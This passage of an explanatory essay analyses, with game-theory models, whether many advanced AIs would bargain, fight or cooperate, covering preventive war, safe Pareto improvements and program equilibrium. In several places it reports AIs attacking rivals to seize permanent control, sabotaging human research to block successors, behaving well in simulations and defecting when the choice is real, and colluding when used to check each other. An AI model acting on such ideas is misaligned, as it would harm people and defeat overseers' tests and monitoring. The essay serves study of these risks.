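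This view is also an argument against leaving the whole problem to smarter AIs. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, thought developers were in a better position to coordinate than the more far-sighted AIs that would succeed their first systems. Developers could build separate AIs designed to get along, or a single AI on behalf of everyone, much like a merger arranged in advance. He thought the single AI would be better for the world, but saw some reasons developers might prefer to keep their systems separate.

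The argument shows that good goals don't guarantee peace, but not how likely war would be. Aligned AIs would have one advantage over the paperclip AI and its neighbours, because the people they serve mostly don't want a ruinous war and could tell them so before any of the AIs made a commitment.

### Intelligence trained alone

Another reason to doubt that capability brings cooperation is how developers train AI. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that mainstream methods treat the world as something that doesn't respond to the AI. The title refers to solipsism, the idea that only one's own mind exists. A language model learns from a fixed body of text and then from a fixed program that scores its answers, and developers measure its progress on fixed tests. An AI trained this way could excel at problems that don't change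 but have little experience of others who change their behaviour in response to it.

They illustrate this with three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables. Each makes fake bookings to secure more tables for its own users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms respond to the apparent demand. Although every system has done its own job perfectly, fully booked restaurants have empty tables on a busy Friday, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

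Trivedi and colleagues call optimization that exploits patterns in other agents' behaviour self-undermining, because the harder an AI exploits a pattern, the sooner the other agents change it. Suppose an AI learns from old records that its neighbours usually give in when someone demands 60 of 100 units. If it makes that demand of everyone, its neighbours will learn to refuse or to demand 60 themselves, and it will no longer be able to predict their behaviour from the records.

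Trivedi and colleagues doubt that trying to predict how the others will adapt would be enough, even for a more capable AI. They argue that an AI has no data on a world that contains an AI like itself, that other agents will react to its predictions, and that the number of possible combinations of behaviour soon becomes unmanageable. They also argue that people in an open society must be able to contest important decisions, so even perfect predictions would not entitle an AI to decide for everyone. This last argument doesn't apply to a hundred AIs that have no obligations to each other. The other three objections matter less if the AIs can make binding commitments, because an agent doesn't need to predict whether a partner will keep a commitment that it can't break.

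They also reject the idea that competition will eliminate uncooperative AIs. They say this would require agents to meet repeatedly, recognize each other and be able to punish cheats, with enough time for selection to work before the damage is done. They think AI systems in today's economy often don't meet these conditions. The hundred AIs would come closer to meeting most of them, since they are few and deal with each other constantly, but a sudden war could still leave too little time for selection.

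Some of the paper's evidence suggests a danger other than failed bargaining. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They count this as a failure of cooperation because they define cooperation as the process by which a whole society finds good arrangements. But the algorithms cooperated successfully with each other at the customers' expense, which is closer to Yudkowsky's coalition than to a war between AIs. The paper also criticizes present training methods, and the hundred AIs could train against each other, much as it recommends.

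### Whether smarter agents would share more

Intelligence might help AIs do what Fearon's states found difficult, which was to prove how strong they were. If AIs could prove their strength, for example by letting others read their code, the strongest would want to do so. An AI that stayed silent would then look weaker than average, so the strongest of the silent ones would want to prove their strength too, and so on until nearly all of them had.

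This works if proof takes few resources and revealing the information does no harm. But an AI whose strength lies in a surprise attack loses that strength by describing it. It might do better to promise to reveal its secrets only if its rival does the same. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2023) studies this approach. Or both AIs could give their secrets to a program that reports only who would probably win and then erases itself. In the war example, that would be enough to restore the bargaining range.

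Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk agree that credible disclosure and commitment could prevent some conflicts. But they think AIs might find such methods too risky to adopt early on, while they are competing hard, and that proving the relevant facts about a very complex mind may take too much computation. Even with better information, the parties could disagree about which split is fair. In DiGiovanni's model, the two AIs have no private information, but they can still lock in demands that add up to 120 percent of what they are dividing.

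### Making failed talks less costly

Agents that can't agree on how to divide resources might still agree to make a failed negotiation less destructive. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Agents can agree to such a change without accepting each other's idea of fairness.

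A simulated war is a simple example. A and B make the same demands as before, but agree that if the demands clash, they will simulate the war and abide by the result. The winner gets all 100 units instead of the 80 that a real war would leave. With a 60 percent chance of winning, A now expects 60 from conflict instead of 48, and B expects 40 instead of 32. They still have to trust the simulation and make the loser hand over its share.

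A surrogate goal protects an AI against threats. Suppose the pi AI builds a successor that dislikes a harmless pattern of lights slightly more than it dislikes losing its computers. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then do better by threatening to display the lights than by threatening to destroy the computers. The successor gives in as often as before, so the threatener loses nothing, but if the threat is carried out, the computers survive.

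Agents may demand more once failing to agree does them less harm. In the simulated war, conflict destroys nothing, so the bargaining range shrinks to a single point, 60 for A and 40 for B. The AIs therefore have to bargain as though clashing demands would still lead to a real war. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying what each AI would need to know about the other's demands to take part safely. One candidate condition is that an AI must demand the same whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme.

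Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem in Chicken by changing all the payoffs together. In their example, one player has an extra move, conceding, which gives it 0 and the other player 8. That player would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding brings the players' total to 8, compared with at most 6 otherwise, so both can gain by agreeing to use this move and share the proceeds. They first commit to real actions and payments that will depend on what each of them writes down, "dare" or "swerve". They then play this symbolic game, which has the payoffs in the last column.

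| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Crashing is less bad, but swerving is also more attractive, so the incentives are the same. In both versions of the game, a player should dare if the other has less than a one in six chance of daring. Whatever the players expect of each other, neither loses by switching to the new version.

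Without the extra move, the two players can still gain by involving an outsider. They agree that if both choose to dare, they will take a safe outcome worth 6 in total instead of crashing, and pay the outsider 24. This leaves them with −9 each, as if they had crashed. They sell the outsider the right to this payment in advance. If each dares one time in six, that right is worth two-thirds of a unit, which the players can split whatever happens. For two of the hundred AIs, any of the other ninety-eight could be the buyer. But the scheme works only if everyone trusts the players to pay and the buyer can't influence how they play.

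Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Adding payments between the players to the symbolic games made improvements larger and much more common. But the payments also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, and randomly generated games may not resemble real disputes between AIs.

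There may be several safe improvements, some better for A and others better for B, so the original bargaining problem could return. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial answer for agents that act through programs. Each program makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash, it proposes less wasteful outcomes and accepts one that the other program also proposes. Under certain conditions, each agent has its own reasons to use such a program, and neither ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demand. If A and B each demand 60 out of 100 and the alternative is a war that destroys almost everything, each gets at least 40.

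The result rests on demanding assumptions. The agents commit simultaneously, and each can check what the other would have done in different circumstances. Each must also believe that its own willingness to renegotiate won't make the other bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to find out which of these assumptions the result doesn't need.

Its agenda says that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but that they or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers have also found current models mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, though they call this evidence anecdotal. In its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center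 on Long-Term Risk reported that it had begun testing whether models make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements, and that a staff shortage was limiting the work.

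## The view that an AI able to pull ahead would not stay a partner

A and B could fail to agree even if neither were growing stronger. Self-improvement adds another danger, because a deal that suits an AI today may not suit it once it is stronger. On this view, an AI that can pull ahead will keep its bargains only while it needs its partners, and partners who foresee this may attack first.

### Selling a discovery or keeping it

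Suppose one of the hundred AIs discovers a much better way to learn. It could sell the method to the other ninety-nine, and each might pay half a percent of what it owns. The seller would then hold about 1.5 percent of all resources, but its customers would have the method too. If the AI kept the method secret, it might have a small chance of taking over everything. Even a 2 percent chance would be worth more on average than the sale, though an AI that values each extra percent of resources less than the last would want better odds.

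Yudkowsky made this argument in footnote 96 of his 2013 report, using the example of a trick that yields superintelligence within five seconds. Even if a buyer would pay a billion dollars for the trick within one second, the finder would do better to say nothing, because no payment could match the superintelligence it was about to gain.

The footnote covers only very powerful discoveries that the finder can exploit quickly. If exploiting a discovery would take two years and the other AIs will make the same discovery within one, the finder may as well sell it. The footnote also assumes that the buyer has different goals. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would willingly give the discovery to another AI with the same goal.

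To pull ahead, an AI must also be able to keep its discoveries secret. Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep moving further ahead of the rest because knowledge crosses borders. China was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia by about 3 percent, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements never spread to chimpanzees. By this reasoning, an AI would be more likely to pull ahead if its design were incompatible with the others', so that they couldn't copy its discoveries.

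In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) thinks several lasting powers are more likely than a single winner. Millidge's reasons include diminishing returns to intelligence, physical limits on hardware and narrow gaps between competitors. If those gaps stay narrow, few discoveries will be powerful enough for the footnote to apply.

### Why the weaker side attacks

An AI's growth can cause a war even if the AI betrays no one. Suppose A and B share 100 units of resources in each of ten periods. A war would permanently destroy 20 of the 100, and the winner would take the other 80 in every period from then on. If they fought today, each would win with probability 0.5, so each would expect 40 per period, or 400 in all. An equal split would give each 500, so both prefer peace.

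Now suppose both know that A will improve itself before the second period, and that it would then win a war with probability 0.9. War would be worth 72 per period to the improved A, so A would concede at most 28 per period. Even if A gives B everything in the first period, B gets at most 100 plus nine times 28, which is 352. B expects 400 from going to war now, so it attacks.

A would be willing to promise B 50 units in every period, but B can't rely on the promise, because the improved A would get more by fighting than by keeping it. The figure of 352 is also a high estimate of B's total. Once A has improved, war is worth only 8 units per period to B, so A could demand 92 per period, leaving B with only 172 in all.

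Fearon called this a commitment problem. It can arise even when A and B agree about who would win, now and later, and each knows exactly what the other wants. B might also be sure that A would never attack it. B fights now to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A was stronger.

German leaders had a similar fear in 1914, when Russia's army was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thought this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, but he didn't think it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same reasoning to countries today and argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence.

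*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such wars between parties that care enough about the future. One side attacks if the rise in the other's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of resources that would survive a war, is greater than the share that war would destroy. Here A's chance rises by 0.4 and 0.8 of the resources would survive, which gives 0.32, more than the 0.2 that war would destroy.

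Powell showed that the same condition explains wars in which neither side is growing but whoever strikes first has an advantage. If the attacker wins with probability 0.65, A and B could each expect 52 per period by striking first, and no split of 100 gives both 52. An AI that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the decision to negotiate shifts power. Fearon compared such rivals to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither trusts the other not to shoot him in the back.

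A concession can also make the other side more powerful, for example if A gives B a data centre they both want. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell found that this problem makes war certain only if a single concession shifts power a lot. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the concession would have to raise the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. A and B could usually avoid so large a shift by transferring computers a few at a time.

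### What would restore peace

Several changes to the example would let A offer B more than B could expect from war.

| Change | B's total from attacking now | Most B could get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 352 |
| War destroys 30 units instead of 20 | 350 | 433 |
| A verified limit stops A's chance of winning at 0.7 | 400 | 496 |
| A's chance rises by only 0.05 per period until it reaches 0.9 | 400 | 600 |
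| A shares its improvement, so the chances stay even | 400 | 600 |

In the last two rows, B can't get more than 600 because A would itself attack for anything less than 400.

Slower growth helps because B can wait and still be able to fight. After one period of slow growth, B would win with probability 0.45, and a war over the remaining nine periods would be worth 324 to it, compared with only 72 after the sudden jump. So under slow growth A can prevent war by giving B 76 units in the first period and gradually less after that, down to 8 in each of the last two. B gets 400 in total, the same as it would from war, and A gets 600. B still ends up with almost nothing per period, but it would never gain by fighting.

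This works only if A's growth takes up much of the time that A and B care about. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2015) showed that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough. Suppose A and B plan for 100 periods instead of ten. B then expects 4,000 from war. Even if A gave B everything for the first eight periods and 28 in each of the other 92, B would get only 3,376. An AI that cares about the distant future therefore has more reason than a short-sighted one to attack a slowly growing neighbour.

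A might welcome a limit on its own growth, because it gets 400 if B attacks and could get more by accepting the limit and living in peace with B. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to restrict its new strength or transfer some of it to its rival. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

Sharing the gains works only if B receives power as well as income. If A paid B a share of its profits, A could stop paying once it was strong enough. B would be safer with a copy of the improvement, or with control over some of the computers that A needs.

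All of these remedies become harder if A can grow in secret. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes work by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro on states that choose to arm. The threat of attack deters a state from arming if a rival can see the arming and respond before it takes effect. It would also deter A, which would get 400 from war and 500 from an equal peace. Wars of this kind therefore require some uncertainty about whether a rival is growing.

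Suppose A can try to improve itself in secret during the first period. If B doesn't notice, A gets 50 in that period and 92 in each of the other nine, or 878 in all. If B notices, it attacks at once and A gets 400. A should try if its chance of escaping notice is above about 21 percent. Peace is also a gamble for B, which gets 500 if A isn't improving itself but only 122 if A is. B should attack if it thinks A is more than about 26 percent likely to be improving itself, so B could attack an innocent A on fairly weak suspicion.

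### When a lead becomes permanent

B can attack first only if it sees the danger in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examined the case where the leading AI strikes instead. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, they asked whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, a leader tries to disable a laggard permanently while the laggard tries to build a defence. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than its head start and the laggard's defence combined. If the attack takes 30 days, the head start is 15 days and the defence takes 3 days, the laggard is safe on day 18 and the attack fails. If the attack takes 6 days and the head start is 60 days, the attack succeeds before the laggard can start its defence. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let these times vary randomly around such values,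 the chance of a single winner was about 0.3 percent in the first case and almost 100 percent in the second.

They thought that attacking might well be quicker than defending, at least early on. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. The defender does better once it can find and repair nearly every flaw.

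A leader that could win might still hold back, depending on how much worse off a failed attack would leave it. If the attack failed, other AIs might retaliate or refuse to trade with it. If failure left it no worse off than not attacking, it would attack however small its chance of success. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to build defences, because a rival might already be preparing to strike.

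Having many rivals also discourages attack. To rule alone, one of the hundred AIs would have to defeat the other ninety-nine before any of them was ready. If it had a 95 percent chance against each of them, and the outcomes were independent, it would beat them all only about 0.6 percent of the time. A flaw that all ninety-nine shared would greatly improve its chances.

The model's main weakness is that its AIs can't bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defended this assumption by arguing that the lagging AI has no reason to make concessions, since the leader could take them and attack anyway. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and their argument doesn't address the remedies in the table. They accepted that a leader with enough to gain from trade might keep an agreement, which would make several AIs more likely to survive.

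### Needing the others

How much a leader would gain from trade depends on what it can't make for itself. Suppose an AI's capability is the square root of the product of its hardware and its software. It can write its own software, but it has to earn money to buy hardware. If it has 100 hours, and each hour produces one unit of either, dividing the time equally gives it a capability of 50, while spending 80 hours on software and 20 on earning money gives it 40. The equal division remains best even if hardware becomes twice as expensive, because each input is of little use without the other.

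So an AI that is improving itself quickly might still spend half its time working for others, but this gives its partners limited protection. The AI can buy their chips while keeping its software secret, and its lead in software will grow. Once it can seize the chips or build its own, it no longer has to work for its partners to get them.

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, Brennan-Marquez was more optimistic, arguing that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. Most of the essay's examples come from nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Rival companies and criminal gangs often look for new markets or divide existing ones, since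 fighting does them more harm as the other side adapts and retaliates.

Brennan-Marquez, writing mainly about AI and humans, argues that greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival but also easier to avoid or work with one, and so sees no reason to expect destruction to become more common. This usefully corrects the idea that an AI will attack merely because it can. The argument would apply well to the hundred AIs if their relative strength stayed much the same.

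But a monkey that tolerates a wolf today will have other chances to stop it, because wolves don't double their strength in a month. If B leaves A alone, it gives up its last chance to stop A. The essay also acknowledges that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species. Two AIs that both want all available matter and energy can't ignore each other for long.

### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

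An AI able to pull ahead might also decide not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, defended three claims:

- An AI that could improve itself has reason to fear more capable AIs, including any that result from its own improvement.
- Such an AI will probably recognize this danger and therefore avoid improving itself.
- If AIs individually want to avoid self-improvement, they can probably resist it together.

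The argument for the first claim is that AIs would have the same trouble controlling their successors as humans have controlling AI. If the paperclip AI builds a more capable AI to collect steel, the new AI might take apart its maker's computers for the metal. Giving the successor the same goal may not help, because if each AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible *itself*, the two are rivals.

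Training can also produce a goal that differs from the one it rewards. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. There were always more chests than keys during training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When there were more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Salib imagines a paperclip AI that similarly came to value bending metal. If it trained a successor with the same rewards, the successor might come to value casting metal instead, and the first AI would consider that a failure.

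For the second claim, Salib thought the most likely order was for AI to learn first to recognize the danger, then to improve itself, and last to make a successor share its goals. He reasoned that most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody had solved the problem of giving a more capable AI the right goals. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would stop improving itself at roughly human level until it had solved that problem. Salib predicted such a plateau, provided that the decision was left to AIs and humans didn't continue without them.

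When Salib wrote, GPT-4 could explain the danger but wasn't very good at AI research. AI now does a growing share of that research at the leading companies. This shows that AI can improve without an AI wanting it to, but it doesn't refute Salib, because the companies decide what to build.

The third claim is about arms races, which could push AIs to improve themselves even if they would all rather not. Salib thought they might avoid this by showing each other their code, or because identical copies can predict each other's choices. He also expected there to be few such AIs at first, which would make agreement easier. They might sabotage human research, for example by adding errors to data and code, to stop people from building something more capable. He acknowledged that their agreement could break down as more such AIs appeared.

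In the example of A and B, A's fear of its successor gives it a reason not to improve itself, while its fear of B gives it a reason to do so. Suppose A could improve without being noticed, but its successor might not share its goals. An equal peace is worth 500 to A. Improving is worth 50 in the first period and another 828 later if the successor keeps A's goals, so A should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is below about 54 percent. But if A expects B to improve in secret, holding back will leave A with only 122. If both improve, they are equals again, and A's successor gets 450 over the last nine periods. A should then improve if its goals have at least a 16 percent chance of surviving.

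Salib's argument is strongest for AIs whose goals are hidden in a neural network. An AI that can read and copy its own utility function, like those in Dai's merger, would have much less to fear from self-improvement, especially if it wants more paperclips no matter who makes them. An AI can also improve itself by getting faster computers, which Salib considered limited and relatively safe, but this may be enough to alarm the other agents.

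### How takeoff speed comes back

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, takeoff speed makes no difference. The leader and the laggard both go through the same takeoff, so its length cancels out. Only the leader's head start and the times needed to attack and to defend matter.

Those times may depend on how fast AI improves. If an attack needs 30 days, a defence needs 3 and the head start is 15, the attack fails. If both AIs become ten times faster, the attack needs 3 days and the defence less than one. The leader then wins easily if the head start is still 15 days, but the attack still fails if the head start also shrinks to a day and a half. Faster AI therefore favours the leader only if the head start doesn't shrink in proportion.

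The shape of the takeoff can also matter. Bostrom imagined a project with a six-month lead over its rival. Its AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and only three more to become a strong superintelligence, which happens three months before the rival reaches the earlier point. The shape of the takeoff makes no difference in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, which assumes that an attack made in time is certain to succeed. They accepted that it would matter if the odds of success depended on how capable each side was when they fought.

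Speed also matters in the example of A and B, where the same rise in A's chance of winning led to war when it took one period and allowed peace when it took eight. In the slow case, A can give B large shares while B is still strong enough to demand them. A sudden takeoff leaves no time for that, and holding talks more often wouldn't solve the problem. The problem doesn't arise if all hundred AIs improve at the same rate, however fast.

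## Whether AIs could verify each other's promises

In the last example, B had a reason to attack because it couldn't rely on A's promise of an equal split. If B could read A's program and see that A would keep its word even after improving, B would no longer have that reason. Dai's merger and Yudkowsky's coalition also need a way for AIs to check each other. Mathematicians have worked out fairly well what such checking could achieve for short programs, but it is much less clear how far their results apply to the AIs people actually build.

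### Comparing programs

Suppose the two neighbours from the arms example each decide, only once, whether to arm. Each gets 1 if neither arms and 0.7 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 1.3 and the other gets 0.2. Each neighbour writes a program to choose for it, and each program receives the other program's code before choosing. A program "cooperates" if it chooses not to arm and "defects" if it chooses to.

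*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A neighbour can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both neighbours submit this program, each gets 1. If one switches to any other program, the other's program defects, and the one that switched gets at most 0.7. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, arming is the better choice because it doesn't affect what the neighbour does, but here the neighbour's program reads the text and reacts to it.

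This equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that two such programs will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is in Python and the other in C++. If each of the hundred AIs wrote its own version, all of them would arm. They could agree on one text beforehand, but if an AI later corrected a spelling mistake in its copy, the others would stop cooperating with it.

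### Looking for a proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, which can describe programs because a number can encode any text. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

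Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This result is harder to see, because each program will cooperate only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both will fail to find a proof and defect. Critch wrote that he had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and that all of them got it wrong at first.

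The proof relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for the statement that P is provable, and let ⊢ P mean that the axioms do prove P. Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the axioms prove that P is true *if it is provable*, then they prove P itself. So the axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements that they also prove outright. This is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" sounds like it should hold for every P, and it may well do so.

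To see why the theorem is true, take a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard way of constructing such self-referring sentences. If the axioms prove L, they also prove that L is provable, and from these two results they prove P. The axioms also prove that if P is provable, P is true. They therefore prove that if L is provable, P is true. This is what L says, so L is provable, and therefore so is P.

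For the two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The proof by Barasz and colleagues then goes as follows:

1. The first program cooperates if it can prove B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, both A and B are then true. So the axioms prove that if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
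4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages and for some that use different axioms.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. A more trusting program might cooperate unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. When two of these meet, Löb's theorem applies to defection instead, and both defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the case where the trusting program meets a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length. FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates, so the trusting program gets the worst possible payoff.

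FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate with anyone. A paperclip maximizer would rather exploit such a program, since it gets 1.3 by arming against a neighbour that never arms. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally. This may be bad for humans if they cannot make their cooperation depend on what an AI's program will do.

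Barasz and colleagues placed no limit on the length of the proofs, but a real computer has to stop searching at some point. Critch considered a FairBot that looks only at proofs of up to *k* characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. But the limits needed may be far beyond what any computer could search. Duclaux and colleagues describe the search as computationally impractical, and they determined what the programs would do by proof rather than by running them.

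### Running the other program

A simpler approach is to run the other program and see what it does. Two programs that both do this would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. If ε is 10 percent and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after ten programs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies this, and so on back to the start, so both cooperate.

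A neighbour that always armed against this program would get 1.3 one time in ten and 0.7 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.76. It would do better by cooperating, which would get it 1. Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that the simulating program also cooperates with FairBot, and with PrudentBot after a small adjustment.

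| Program | Meets its exact copy | Meets one of the other three | Meets a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-matcher | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates, except with the copy-matcher | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates, except with the copy-matcher | Defects |
| Simulating program | Cooperates | Cooperates, except with the copy-matcher | Cooperates |

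So the hundred AIs would not all need to use the same method. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation may never end when there are more than two players. If each program simulates two others, each simulation can start two more. If each of the hundred AIs simulated the other ninety-nine, ε would have to be about 99 percent to be sure of stopping, so each would nearly always cooperate without checking. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels deep the simulations go.

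### Many stable deals

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, a folk theorem, about which outcomes can be stable when programs can read each other. An outcome is a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by some choice of strategies and each player gets at least its threat point, which is the most it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. The programs sustain such an outcome by following the agreed plan if all their texts match and punishing any player whose text is different.

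In the arms example, the threat point is 0.7, because that is the best a neighbour can do if the other arms. Cooperation, which gives each 1, is therefore stable. An arms race is also stable, because if both submit programs that always arm, neither gains by switching. A lopsided deal can be stable too. Suppose both submit a program under which A arms 37.5 percent of the time and B never does. A gets about 1.11 on average and B gets 0.7. B can't improve on this, because A would arm every time if B submitted any other program.

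Readable programs therefore help agents enforce a deal but don't determine which deal they reach. If A submits a program that accepts only the lopsided plan and B submits one that accepts only the equal plan, the texts don't match and both arm. Barasz and colleagues wrote that programs like theirs face a bargaining problem in games with more than one good outcome, and that their results don't show how to solve it.

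Some evidence suggests that bad equilibria might not last. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which higher-scoring kinds became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every population they tried ended up cooperating, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. But the programs were playing a prisoner's dilemma with equal payoffs, where the best deal is obvious.

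### Revealing a secret only to a partner who won't use it

Reading a program doesn't necessarily reveal what its owner knows, and private information can cause a war even between agents that can keep promises. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a related problem in business, where firms often need to share secrets to make a good deal but can't promise not to exploit what they learn. Non-disclosure agreements only partly solve this, because someone has to monitor compliance and sue after a breach.

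*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* gives an example about war. One country doesn't know whether another's army is strong or weak. The first country could send inspectors, but they would also discover the location of a weak point in the second country's defenses, which the first could then attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection even though proof of its strength could prevent a war.

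The paper's solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, such as a program, that reveals that side's secrets only to an opponent whose device will use them as agreed. The devices then carry out a plan that depends on what they have learned. If one side submits a different device, the others punish it and reveal nothing to it. The paper proves another folk theorem, which shows that with these devices even outcomes that waste nothing can be stable. It also extends Oesterheld's simulating program to show how to build the devices as programs.

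In an earlier example, A didn't know how much war was worth to B, so it made a demand that risked war and expected to get 72 of the 100 units on average. Suppose B could prove this value, but only by revealing where its main computers are. With conditional disclosure, A could commit to leaving the computers alone and taking 64 units if war is worth 32 to B, or 84 if it is worth 12. There would then be no war, A would expect 76 units on average, and B would get 4 more units in either case.

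The two AIs would still have to agree on those figures beforehand. In 2023, the paper also described the necessary abilities as "inaccessible to current systems" and treated its result as an upper limit on what very transparent agents could achieve.

### Reading a neural network

All of these results assume that a program's text reveals what the agent will do. But today's most capable AIs are neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. A FairBot that met one would find no proof and would defect, even if the network would have cooperated.

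Simulation can work on a network that nobody understands, but only if the network behaves the same way in a simulation as it does in reality. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed can't detect when they are being simulated. A capable AI might be able to, perhaps because it finds no sign of recent events or the situation looks contrived. It could then cooperate in every simulation and defect when the choice was real.

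Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They proved that if a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, in which players cannot read each other's programs. This applies to an AI that others can only test from outside, if it can distinguish tests from real situations. In the arms example, both neighbours would arm no matter how many tests each had passed.

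Programs can cooperate without complete information about each other, provided the information reveals something about behaviour. In the same paper's simulations, programs cooperated only if they were confident enough that their opponent was of a suitable kind. When they required 80 percent confidence, signals that removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent produced no cooperation, while signals that removed 48 percent produced full cooperation. When 50 percent confidence was enough, the signals had to remove only 7 or 14 percent of the uncertainty, depending on the kind of signal. Programs that required certainty needed complete information. The sharp threshold partly depends on how an unsolved problem about the length of proofs is treated, but under either treatment cooperation was stable when programs could learn enough about each other.

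Duclaux and colleagues did that research to stop AIs from colluding when people use them to check each other. Their results suggest that people might prevent such cooperation by limiting what AIs can learn about each other. Nobody would impose such limits on the hundred AIs, and those seeking partners would have a reason to make themselves easier for others to understand.

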